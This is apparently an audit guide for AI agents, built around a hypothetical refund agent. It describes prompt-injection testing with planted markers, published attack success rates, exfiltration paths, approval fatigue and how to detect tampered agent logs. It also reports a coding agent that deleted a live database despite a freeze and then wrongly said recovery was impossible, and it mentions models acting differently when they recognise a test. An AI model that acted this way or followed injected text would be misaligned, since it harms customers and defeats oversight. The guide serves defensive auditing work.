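Auditors test whether text in a channel can steer the agent by planting a marker, an instruction to do something harmless that the agent would otherwise have no reason to do. For the refund agent, the marker could be an instruction to look up a particular order unrelated to the ticket. Auditors use a different order number in each channel, so they can tell from the order system's log which channel's text the agent followed.

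1. Set up the test copy with the live agent's configuration, and connect it to test versions of the payment and email systems so that no mistake can cost money.
2. Put the marker order's number in the standing instructions and run the agent once, to confirm that it is able to make the lookup.
3. Run ordinary tickets without markers, to confirm that the agent doesn't look up those orders anyway.
4. Plant a marker in one channel by the route that a real writer would use, such as the customer form, so that any filters have a chance to remove it.
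5. Check the saved context. If the agent never opened the attached file, the trial says nothing about attachments and doesn't count.
6. Count a success only if the order system's log contains the lookup.
7. Repeat with several wordings and different tickets, and then move on to the next channel.

The definition of success in step 6 excludes replies that only mention the marker, because an agent that writes "the attachment asks me to look up another order, which I have ignored" has repeated the instruction without following it. An agent can also make the lookup without mentioning it.

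Tests need to be repeated because the same model can respond differently to the same ticket. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also lists sensitivity to small changes in wording among the ways language models are unreliable, so 60 trials of a single sentence measure little more than the agent's response to that sentence.

Auditors should report the counts for each channel separately, with a confidence interval. If the marker reaches the model in 60 trials and the agent ignores it every time, the true rate at which the agent follows those wordings could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. A single success proves that the channel can steer the agent. The severity depends on the agent's permissions, since an agent that looks up an irrelevant order at a stranger's request might also pay one if it is allowed to.

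A result of zero is weaker evidence than it appears, because auditors use plain sentences and an attacker can keep searching for one that works. The agent may also recognise the test and change its behaviour, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let this affect a real choice, in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how, or how much, this awareness changes what the model does. The transcripts also came from a general audit of behaviour rather than injection tests, so auditors can't use the percentage to correct the result of a marker test. They can at least copy the style of real tickets and avoid the word "test"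 in names and order numbers.

### Injection rates for current models

Developers now publish results from their own injection tests, and the best models have improved quickly. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect attacks in OpenAI's tests, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI generated these attacks with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also used to train Astra, so the model may do worse against other kinds of attack.

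The security company Gray Swan runs an outside benchmark of attacks that people submitted to public competitions and that worked on several models. Anthropic reports results for 1,804 of these attacks and OpenAI for 1,810. The other results in the table come from Anthropic's card, and most involve attackers that improve with practice.

| Model | Setting | Attempts | Did the attacker adapt? | Successful attacks |
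|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan benchmark | Up to 15 per scenario | No | 0.1% on one attempt, 1.0% within 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan benchmark | Up to 15 per scenario | No | 8.5% within 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Writing code | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | Yes, to the test scenarios | 56.87% of attempts, in 38 scenarios |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Writing code, with probes | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | Yes, to the test scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, in 36 scenarios |
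| Claude Fable 5.1 | Using a computer through its screen | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | Yes, to the test scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, in 2 scenarios |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Using a web browser | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | No, the attacks came from tests on an older model | 2.64% of attempts, in 10 scenarios |

As an extra safeguard, probes inspect tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them. For the browser, Anthropic also tested a mode that combines probes with a second safeguard that blocks dangerous tool calls. No attack succeeded in any of the 110 scenarios.

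The same model can therefore look almost immune or very weak, depending on the attacker. Anthropic regards the coding test as unrealistically hard on the model because the attacker practised on the same 40 scenarios, whereas real attackers usually don't know the details of their target and risk detection with each attempt. That is a fair point about most attackers, but it only partly applies to the refund agent. A dishonest customer can't practise on the retailer's harness, but can open ticket after ticket and learn from the replies which wordings work. How soon the retailer would notice depends on whether it is watching for repeated attempts.

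The coding results also show that the model named in the configuration isn't always the one that answers. When a classifier suspects that a request involves hacking, it can route the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks in the coding test were on requests that Opus 4.8 answered, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a success. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 resists such attacks, since the classifier may have diverted the most dangerous ones before Fable 5.1 could read them. Auditors should check whether the agent log records which model answered each request, because without that record they can't tell which model's test results apply.

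### Why a published rate doesn't carry over

A published attack success rate depends on the channel as well as the model. VentureBeat compared two sets of results for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. In a restricted coding setting, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, rising to 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

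Those last two numbers also show why auditors can't calculate the risk of repeated attempts from the risk of one. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would have a 98% chance of succeeding within 20 attempts. The measured rate was still below 80% after 200, so some situations must have been far easier to attack than others. An agent whose daily work resembles the easier situations could be much more vulnerable than the average.

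In May 2026, results for another benchmark, LivePI, varied just as widely between channels. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* lists overall attack success rates for five models, from 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Group chat (n=15)* lists a 100% success rate against all five when the hostile text arrived in a group chat. With only 15 cases, the 95% interval for each model runs from about 78% to 100%, but even 78% is more than twice the highest overall rate. A company that approved an agent for its group chats based on the overall score would have badly underestimated the danger.

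Messages from other agents are another input channel. OpenAI gave models a browsing task in a setting with a message board where other agents had supposedly left improper instructions, such as to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of samples. Astra followed them in none, although it interacted with the board in 27%. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so 52% is not an estimate of how often it happens in ordinary use.

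Models from the same developer can differ too. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol withstood 97.13% of indirect attacks, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). If the tests were the same, its failure rate was about 14 times Astra's, and a company that switched from Astra to Sol to save money could no longer rely on Astra's result. New versions also appear quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.1's successor on 9 November, ten weeks after the card for Fable 5.1, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November.

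Even an attack success rate for the right model and channel measures only the share of attempts that succeed. As TechRepublic notes, this is not the probability of a breach in production, which also depends on how many people attack the agent and what its permissions let them do. A vendor's figures can help a retailer choose between models, but only a test of the retailer's own agent shows whether its filters and harness work together.

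### What the agent could read and what it did read

Inputs can also contain personal and confidential data that the agent doesn't need. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a calendar assistant that can access everyone's meetings instead of only those of the person who asked. Such access might do no harm for months, until an injected instruction exploits it. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot with a 2025 entry in the public vulnerability register, let outside text extract data without any action by the user, according to Cross. The audit checks the routes by which data can leave when it tests the agent's outputs.

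For each type of data, auditors compare four things.

| What to establish | Evidence |
|---|---|
| What the agent could read | Permissions in the order and ticket systems, with their history for September |
| What its tools read | Those systems' own logs of which records each account opened |
| What reached the model | The saved contexts |
| What the work required | The tickets assigned to the agent and the orders they concern |

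A tool may read more data than it passes to the model. An order lookup might fetch a customer's whole record but pass on only the item, price and delivery date. The order system's log will show that a tool opened the record, and the saved context will show that the address and telephone number never reached the model. Without the saved context, an auditor could report a disclosure that didn't happen.

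The most important check for customers compares the records the tools read with the records the work required. Auditors match each order the agent opened in September with a ticket from the same customer. An opened order with no such ticket needs an explanation, which could be a mistyped order number, an overly broad search or an injected instruction. The retailer can make later audits easier by adding a fictional customer's record to the order system. This customer has no tickets, so the agent should never have a reason to open the record.

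Many systems log changes to data but not reads, unless somebody turns that logging on. Suppose the retailer claims that its agent opened only the orders of customers who had written in, and the order system kept no log of reads. A saved context that contains another customer's order can contradict the claim. If the auditors find no such context, they can't tell whether the claim is true, because the harness's own records aren't enough to support it. They would then report what the agent could have read.

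Auditors also can't tell from the agent's permissions what information customers will volunteer. A customer may attach a bank statement to prove a payment, and the agent will read the whole page to find one line. Auditors can search the saved contexts for patterns such as card numbers. They should note how many they find and in which tickets, without copying the numbers into their own files.

At the hypothetical retailer, the refund agent and the nightly batch job share a key, which complicates the comparison. Unless the order system's log records which program made each read, the auditors may find thousands of September reads with no matching ticket and be unable to tell whether the agent made any of them.

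## Outputs and actions: testing what the agent does and who approved it

An agent's output is either text for a person to read, such as a note explaining to a manager why a refund is due, or an action that changes another system, such as a payment. Sending an email counts as an action because it puts a message in someone else's inbox.

Auditors can check an agent's messages by reading a sample and comparing the facts and promises with the order system and the refund policy. Reading messages isn't enough to check actions, because an agent's account of its own action can be wrong. Suppose the refund agent tells a customer that €80 is on its way. The payment may have failed, or the harness may have stopped waiting for a reply and sent the payment again, so that the customer received €160. The message would read the same in every case. Auditors therefore need an effect record, which is an independent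 record written by the system that the action changed.

The tests of actions go in this order:

1. List every action the agent can take and its destination.
2. Mark the actions that nobody can reliably undo.
3. Test the limits at the receiving system.
4. Find out where the agent can send data.
5. Check who approved the actions that needed approval, and how carefully.

### Actions, destinations and what can be undone

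The list of actions the agent can take should come from its tool definitions and permissions, because the agent log omits actions it could take but hasn't yet. The constructed refund agent takes four kinds of action in its ordinary work, and its 14 unused permissions may allow others.

| Action | Destination | Effect record | Can the retailer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Order system | Log of reads, if somebody turned it on | Nothing changes |
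| Pay a refund | The customer's card or bank account | Payment ledger | Only with a second transaction, which may fail |
| Email a customer | The customer's mail provider | Mail system's log | No |
| Save a summary | The agent's memory | None, because the harness writes the memory | Yes, if somebody can find the entry |

If the owner says that a backup makes an action reversible, auditors should ask for a trial restoration, because claims about recovery can be wrong. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, a software hosting company. According to his posts on X, he had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it ran a command that wiped the live database. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.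 The agent then told him that a rollback could not bring the data back, but he tried one and it worked.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion on X and called it "unacceptable". He said Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones and was working on a mode in which the agent could only plan and discuss.

Lemkin's freeze existed only as text in a conversation, and the agent still had access to delete the data. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites a similar case, in which a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting" but it began deleting messages from her inbox. In both cases, an auditor could have exposed the weakness by trying to delete a worthless test record while the instruction was in force.

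### Limits at the receiving system

The refund agent may pay up to €200 without approval, and auditors need to know which system enforces that limit. If only the harness checks the amount, anyone who calls the payment system directly with the agent's key can pay more. On the test copy, the auditors use the agent's credential to request refunds of €200 and €200.01 without approval. The payment system should pay the first and refuse the second. They then repeat the larger request with an approval for a different order, because an approval that isn't tied to a specific order and amount could be used for a payment nobody agreed to.

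A limit on each payment does not limit the total. Forty refunds of €200 come to €8,000, and none needs approval. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* identifies limits on combined actions as one of the two main unsolved problems in its field. The auditors can request two refunds of €150 on one order, then a rapid series on different orders, and note whether and when the payment system stops paying. They also send one request twice, as a harness might after a timeout, to see whether the payment system pays twice.

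Finally, they ask the agent itself for a refund above the limit and watch what it does after the refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make permission decisions, points out that agents are built to look for another route when somebody denies a request. That is often useful, but a refund agent that can't pay €300 might pay €150 twice.

### Paths by which private data can leave

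*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) explains the case for controls at the network boundary, which is that most changes an agent can make to other systems require an outbound request. It found only one paper on this approach, but the basic test is simple. Auditors set up their own web server and try to reach it from the machine that runs the test copy. An entry in the server's log proves that the machine can send data out. They should also look up a random name under a domain they control from that machine, because a machine that can't open web pages may still send name lookups, and the name itself can carry data.

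Blocking the network doesn't close the channels the agent needs for its job. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it asks to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so a list of approved destinations wouldn't stop the disclosure.

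To find such paths, auditors make a table that pairs each of the agent's input channels with each of its outward channels, and write in each cell what could leave by that route. The table for the refund agent is below.

| Input channel | Email to a customer | Reference text on a refund | Memory, then an email in a later run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket text and attachments | The customer's details, sent to a wrong address | Details that the customer typed | One customer's details in a reply to another |
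| Order details | Another customer's address or purchases | The contents of an order | Another customer's purchases, perhaps weeks later |
| Memory | Details from earlier tickets | Details from earlier tickets | Old details that the agent saves again |
| System prompt | Internal refund rules | Internal refund rules | Internal refund rules |

A path is most dangerous when a stranger can write to one input, another input holds private data, and the stranger can read the output. The refund agent meets all three conditions. A dishonest customer could attach a PDF with a hidden line asking for details of the latest order that was sent to another address, then read the answer in the agent's reply. The retailer can block this path by making the lookup tool return only orders that belong to the ticket's author. The memory column is easier to overlook because one run saves the data and another discloses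 it, and each can look harmless on its own.

Two other channels would have the same entry in every row. A request to an outside website could carry anything in the context or nothing, depending on the result of the network test. The model's provider receives the whole context by design, so the auditors check what the contract allows it to keep.

A log of tool names is a poor substitute for this table. Chen and colleagues describe a hypothetical coding agent that reads hidden instructions in a bug report, sends the developer's cloud credentials to a stranger and deletes the project's history. Its logs record only calls that look legitimate. To test a path, auditors put a random phrase in a fictional order, plant a request for that order in a ticket, and search the test mail system for the phrase. If they don't find it, they still have to read the replies, because the agent may have reworded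 or encoded the phrase.

### A checkpoint before each tool call

A checkpoint is software that decides whether a tool call may run. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes how Aegis, the checkpoint mentioned in the first section, handles a call.

1. Code inside the harness catches the call and pauses the agent.
2. Aegis extracts all the text in the call's arguments, including text nested many levels deep.
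3. It compares the text with 22 patterns typical of attacks, such as a database command hidden in a search.
4. It checks the call against the organisation's policies.
5. It allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person, who has five minutes to review the arguments and the warning.
6. It signs a record of the decision and adds it to a hash chain.

Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in its curated test set. It also flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), all ordinary database queries with an "or" condition, which matches one of its patterns for suspicious calls. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than about 23 milliseconds. Users would hardly notice, since a model typically needs at least a second to reply.

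The 48 attacks came from techniques that security researchers had already documented, and the patterns cover nearly the same categories. The result is good evidence that Aegis stops familiar attacks, but it can't be used to estimate how many real attacks Aegis would stop, because the 48 weren't a random sample of real attacks. Even a random sample of that size with no misses would be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 7%. Only two of the 48 tried to send data out, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may miss new variants. Some harmful calls also contain nothing suspicious, as when a customer who returned no goods talks the agent into a €190 refund.

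Trying to catch every ambiguous call can block many harmless ones. The checkpoint in *Parallax* (2026) blocked 277 of 280 attacks in its default setting, with no false alarms on 50 harmless calls. The strictest setting blocked all 280 attacks but also 36% of the harmless calls, which few businesses would tolerate for long.

Aegis can't stop a call that bypasses it, such as one from a script that uses the agent's key directly. Auditors should try such a call on the test copy. They should also switch Aegis off to see whether tools keep running, and let a held refund time out to confirm that no money moves.

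### Scanning the agent's code

Auditors can look for weak tools without running the agent. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents a scanner that reads an agent's code and configuration. Among other checks, it traces whether text from a user or a model can reach a dangerous operation, such as running a command. It gives each result a confidence score.

Nian and colleagues report a scan of six open-source projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent. The scanner produced 617 findings, 64% of them in the category "tool misuse". This label means that a tool accepts text from the model without checking it, whether or not anyone has misused the tool.

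These findings are warnings, because the scanner never ran the agents or attacked them. An attacker may be unable to reach the weak code, or a check elsewhere may stop the harmful text. The scanner follows data only within a single function, so it can miss a check in another function. Only 134 of the 617 warnings were in its highest confidence tier.

The researchers who built the scanner also built a benchmark with 42 known flaws, on which the scanner found 40 and raised six false alarms. When it scanned OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, it raised 680 warnings and classed 615 of them as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately trusts its extensions. An auditor who gets a warning about a tool can send harmless text through that tool on the test copy and see whether the dangerous operation runs.

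### How good the human approvals were

An approval record can prove that an employee clicked a button before a payment, but not that the employee checked anything. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if approvals are a formality, the agent is more autonomous in practice than its policy says. It recommends evidence such as what the screen displayed, how long approvers took, how often they edited or refused a request, and the quality of a sample of their reviews.

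What the approval screen shows makes a large difference. Hossain and colleagues gave each of 80 volunteers one of four approval screens and 12 requests from an agent to decide on. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
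| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Arguments, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The benefit of stating the consequence is uncertain because the 95% interval for the adjusted difference between the last two screens runs from about 20 points better to 4 points worse. The study used only correct statements, but the software meant to produce them missed about 11% of violations in a separate test. The volunteers were unpaid and had no money of their own at stake, so a refund manager might do better. Even with the best screen, the volunteers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests.

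Many real screens resemble the top row. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script. The prompt looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) recommends building the screen from the action that will run, not from the agent's description of it. In its tests, which used language models as approvers, this largely removed the influence of the agent's justifications. Auditors should save the screen as approvers saw it in September, because a later redesign could make their decisions look better informed than they were.

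Decision times need similar care. In Yan's experiment, 34 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant and took an average of 142 seconds to decide on 18 actions, or about eight seconds per action. They approved 40.3% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task, or about 32% excluding a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people might welcome.

At the retailer, the gap between one person's successive approvals is a better guide to how carefully they reviewed each refund than the time between a request and its approval. The latter could include a lunch break, whereas a manager who approved 20 refunds in a minute did not read them properly.

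Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most prompts concern safe commands. A test with commands known to be dangerous gives stronger evidence. Testers caught only 143 of 1,053, according to Hyrax, a website that reported Anthropic's figures. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it used the comparison to justify replacing manual review with an automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

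*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents or concerning practices approved actions this way more often than others, perhaps because the heaviest users hear of more incidents and face more approval prompts.

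A low refusal rate can therefore mean either that the requests were good or that the approvers stopped reading them. *Agent Reliability Profiles* suggests planting wrong requests among the real ones and blocking them from taking effect, even if they are approved. For the refund agent, these could be refunds with the wrong amount or for an order that never existed. This test only measures how well people review now. To check the September reviews, a second person can decide a sample of the same requests without seeing the first decisions.

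### Approving batches or single actions

If approvers tire, they might catch more dangerous actions when asked to review less often. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is reliable for 25 requests and then gets steadily worse. When the system sent every action to this reviewer, 57% of dangerous actions got through, compared with 42% when it sent only 64% of actions. These numbers follow from the fatigue Turan assumed and don't measure real people.

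An agent can ask for approval less often if users approve its actions in batches. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which suggests that they read plans more closely than single prompts. Some may have wanted a different approach, though, and a plan is usually less exact than a list of payments. A list can also reveal patterns that single prompts hide, such as two refunds on one order. The main argument against batches is that one careless click approves everything on the list.

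People who see fewer prompts do not necessarily review them more closely. Yan had another 35 people set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. Unlike a batch, a standing rule covers future actions that nobody has seen. These participants received an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, yet they approved 66.8% of the out-of-task actions that reached them. Selection may explain part of the difference, since people who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts about it.

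The retailer's agent makes about ten large refunds a day. A manager can read that many one at a time, so single approvals suit this agent better. Batches make more sense for an agent that produces hundreds of similar, reversible requests, as long as the list shows each request's exact arguments.

### The 310 large refunds

For September, the payment processor lists 310 refunds above €200 under the refund agent's key. The auditors match each refund to an approval in the approval system by order and amount, and check that the approval came before the payment.

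| Refunds | Evidence of approval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 302 | A signed-in employee's prior grant for that order and amount | Met the rule |
| 5 | Only a confirmation in the agent's chat | Broke the rule |
| 3 | None, but the payments fall in an hour whose grant log was lost | Undecidable |

Under the agreed wording of the claim, the five chat confirmations don't count as approvals. The grant log is complete from each of the five requests to its payment, so no valid approval can be missing from it. The agent shares its key with the nightly batch job, but the five payments appear in the agent's own log, which establishes that the agent made them.

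For the other three, any record of a grant made before the lost hour would have survived, and the auditors found none, but somebody may have approved them during that hour. As in the email case, the auditors report the lost log separately.

The five violations therefore contradict the retailer's claim that a person approves every refund above €200, whatever happened to the other three refunds. Without those five, the auditors could not have confirmed or refuted the claim because of the lost hour. The auditors report that at least five and at most eight of the 310 refunds (1.6% to 2.6%) went out without a valid approval.

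The five payments also show that the payment system accepted refunds above €200 without a grant. The retailer can fix this by having the payment system check the approval system for a matching grant before it pays any refund above the limit.

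## Logs: testing whether the record is complete and true

The auditors could check September's 310 large refunds because the payment processor and the approval system keep their own records. The agent log may be the only evidence for other questions, such as which ticket led to a refund or which model proposed it. Auditors therefore test whether the log has the fields they need, whether anyone has edited it, and whether it leaves out real events or contains invented ones.

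### The fields of a useful entry

A log entry should let someone who wasn't there find the same event in other systems and check it against the rules. A good entry for one payment by the constructed refund agent would look like this.

| Field | Example | What the auditor does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Run and entry | Run 31806, entry 7 | Looks for gaps in the numbering |
| Time | 14 September 2026, 10:22:07.314 UTC | Puts events from several systems in order |
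| Correlation identifier | rf-7c41e9 | Finds the same refund in the approval record and the payment ledger |
| Agent and version | refund-agent 3.2.0 | Finds the configuration in force |
| Model that replied | Exact name and version | Detects a switch to another model |
| Source of the request | Ticket 88213 | Checks that the customer asked for this refund |
| Tool and arguments | pay_refund, order 50917, €249.00, original card | Compares the amount and destination with the approval |
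| Authority | Token fingerprint 5e1b…, grant g-2093 | Looks up who approved the payment, and when |
| Stage and result | After the call, accepted, payment p-66120 | Looks for the payment in the ledger |
| Writer | Harness | Decides how far to rely on the entry |
| Protection | Hash of entry 6, signature | Checks for later edits |

"Accepted" means only that the harness received a success message. The customer's bank may still reject the payment an hour later, so this field can't replace the ledger. Refused and failed calls need entries too. Without them, an agent that made nine forbidden attempts before one permitted payment would appear to have made only the last call.

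*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common log format with 12 mandatory fields, one of which states whether the harness wrote the entry before or after the action. For high-risk systems, it requires one entry before every payment and another after it. An entry written only afterwards can't show that a permission check came first, and if the harness crashes between the payment and the entry, the payment is missing from the log.

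The format has gaps, however. The model's name is optional, there is no field for a grant, and the tool's arguments appear only as a hash. An auditor can't tell from the log alone how much the agent paid, but one who already knows the order and the amount can calculate the hash and see whether it matches.

### Identifiers, hash chains, signatures and timestamps

The last few fields work together as follows.

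1. The harness creates a random correlation identifier for the refund and sends it with the call. The payment processor stores the identifier with the payment.
2. The harness writes its entry and includes a hash of the previous entry.
3. It signs the entry with a private key.
4. At regular intervals, it sends the hash of the latest entry to an outside timestamp service. The service returns a signed token that contains the hash and the time.

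In Sharif's format, the hash stored in entry *N* is

prev_hash(*N*) = SHA-256(JCS(record(*N* − 1)))

where JCS is a standard way of writing out data so that the same data always produces the same bytes, and SHA-256 turns those bytes into a fingerprint. Suppose someone changes €80 to €180 in entry 500. The entry's hash changes and no longer matches the one in entry 501. The editor can correct entry 501, but that changes its hash too, so the repair has to continue to the end of the log.

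A computer can do this in seconds, and an editor who has the signing key can sign the new entries too. The outside timestamp exposes the rewrite because its token contains the old hash. A company that obtains one timestamp a day therefore has up to a day to rewrite new entries unnoticed.

| Mechanism | What a successful check proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation identifier | Two systems recorded the same call | Whether the call was permitted |
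| Hash chain | The entries are consistent with one another | Whether somebody rebuilt the whole chain |
| Signature | Somebody with the key signed this content | Whether the content is true |
| Outside timestamp | This entry and those before it in the chain existed by that time | How long after the event the harness wrote them |

Correlation identifiers matter most when refunds look alike. If a customer receives two €20 refunds on one order, the amount and the order number won't show which log entry belongs to which payment. When the harness repeats a call after a timeout, it should reuse the identifier, so that a double payment appears in the log as two payments under one identifier.

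Auditors should also find out where each chain begins and ends. Sharif's format starts a new chain for every session, so deleting a whole session leaves the other chains intact. If the refund agent handles each ticket in its own session, somebody could remove a refund from the log without breaking any other chain. Sharif recommends storing each session's final hash in a separate append-only system, which would expose the deletion if the session had closed properly.

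### A valid chain on a false record

Hash chains, signatures and timestamps protect a log entry after the harness has written it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the harness writes a false record. They added a hash chain to the log of aider, an open-source coding agent, and changed aider's harness. In 14 runs the changed harness left the model's reply out of the log, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

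The researchers also looked for better protection in 16 agent frameworks, which are software packages for building and running agents. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent. Thirteen had no such protection at all, and three had only an append-only log that the same software wrote. A language model made these judgements from the source code and had to quote the file and line for each. A model from another company gave the same judgement on 15 of the 16 and also passed none. People checked a sample of the audit's other questions but not this one, so the result depends on the two models reading the code correctly.

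Records can also lose content without anyone intending it. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends more than one in a reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and requests a single call, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. It also fails to record some calls whose arguments it rejects. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent as released and found tool calls missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. Of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

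### What readers notice

Dai and colleagues tested whether an experienced reviewer could spot a false record by reading it. They had five harnesses run 14 programming tasks of up to seven minutes each. Eight of the tasks recreated failures from real production incidents, and six came from a standard benchmark. Three AI models read the records, along with the failing test from before each run and the final code changes. The models described the agent's steps, identified the fault and judged whether anyone had altered the record. They also had to quote the passages they relied on, and a program labelled each passage with its author. Volunteers repeated several of these measurements on samples.

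With the records, the models identified the fault in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with 17% or less when they saw only the final code. But all three overstated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of their quotations that rested on more than the agent's own words, and 4% to 15% of the quoted passages didn't appear in the material at all. An auditor who asks a model to review a log should therefore check its quotations as well as its conclusion.

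For the question about alterations, the researchers copied 115 records and removed, changed or added one item in each copy. They made the edits carefully enough that a strong model, shown both versions side by side, did no better than chance at picking the altered one.

| Reader | Altered records called altered | Clean records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
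| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini detected the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five clean records. If one record in a hundred were altered, about 98% of the records it flagged would be clean. For Claude, which had a much lower false alarm rate, the figure would still be about 91%.

Readers had even more trouble detecting replies that aider's harness had left out. When the researchers asked directly whether each record was faithful, Claude doubted 7 of the 14 records with an omission and 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek doubted 8 of the 14 with an omission and 11 of 14 honest ones. Claude flagged all 14 records with an invented sentence. DeepSeek flagged 11 of those 14, the same as for honest records, so its flags didn't help tell the two apart. Stronger models have come out since, but even a perfect reader can't detect a dropped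 message if the record shows no sign that anything is missing.

### Comparing the log with a second record

Dai and colleagues' remedy is an independent record, which they call a ledger. It relies on a harness having to communicate with the model and act on its surroundings.

1. A proxy, a program through which all traffic between the harness and the model has to pass, records every request and reply.
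2. Another program records every process that starts on the agent's machine and every file that changes.
3. After the run, a comparison program looks in the harness's log for each item in the ledger. An item missing from the log is an omission.
4. The program then looks in the ledger for each item in the log. An item missing from the ledger is a fabrication or a rewrite.

In the most convincing test, the researchers fixed every matching rule before the first of 84 runs with GPT-5.5. The two comparisons found 64 of 66 alterations. The search for fabrications and rewrites flagged none of the 84 clean records, though the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 4%. The search for omissions correctly flagged 15 of the clean records, because SWE-agent had dropped calls from them.

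An earlier test shows why it matters that the rules were fixed before the test. The comparisons found 109 of 115 alterations in records from five harnesses, but with the exemptions the researchers had named beforehand, they also flagged 37 of 115 clean records. Most of these false alarms had the same harmless cause, a final tool result that the harness never sent back to the model. After the researchers exempted such cases, only one false alarm remained. An auditor who connects a new harness should expect to adjust the rules too, and should then measure the error rate on records that weren't used for the adjustment.

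The researchers also tried to defeat their method by giving a model the rules and the ledger and asking it to add fabrications that the comparison would miss. All 65 attempts that used newly written text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the record succeeded. A one-line repair, which allowed each ledger item to account for only one log item, stopped all 50 attempts in the next round. However, it also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness that the original rule had passed.

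A harness can also give the model false information. In 14 runs, the researchers made the harness change failing test results to passing ones before the model read them. The false results entered the ledger's record of model traffic and misled an AI reader that had the ledger. The other half of the ledger recorded the test process's exit code, a number that shows whether the process succeeded. The exit code revealed the falsification in all 11 runs where there was a failing result to change.

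If the harness never sends a tool's final output to the model, the ledger can check only the exit code. The ledger also doesn't cover prompts the harness writes itself. It depends on an honest operator, since a company that controls the ledger could rewrite it. To address that risk, the researchers obtained the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls from the GPT-5.5 runs, which matched the ledger byte for byte. They checked only one provider, and this safeguard isn't available when a provider keeps no copies. All the tasks were short programming jobs, so there is no measured detection rate for an agent that pays refunds.

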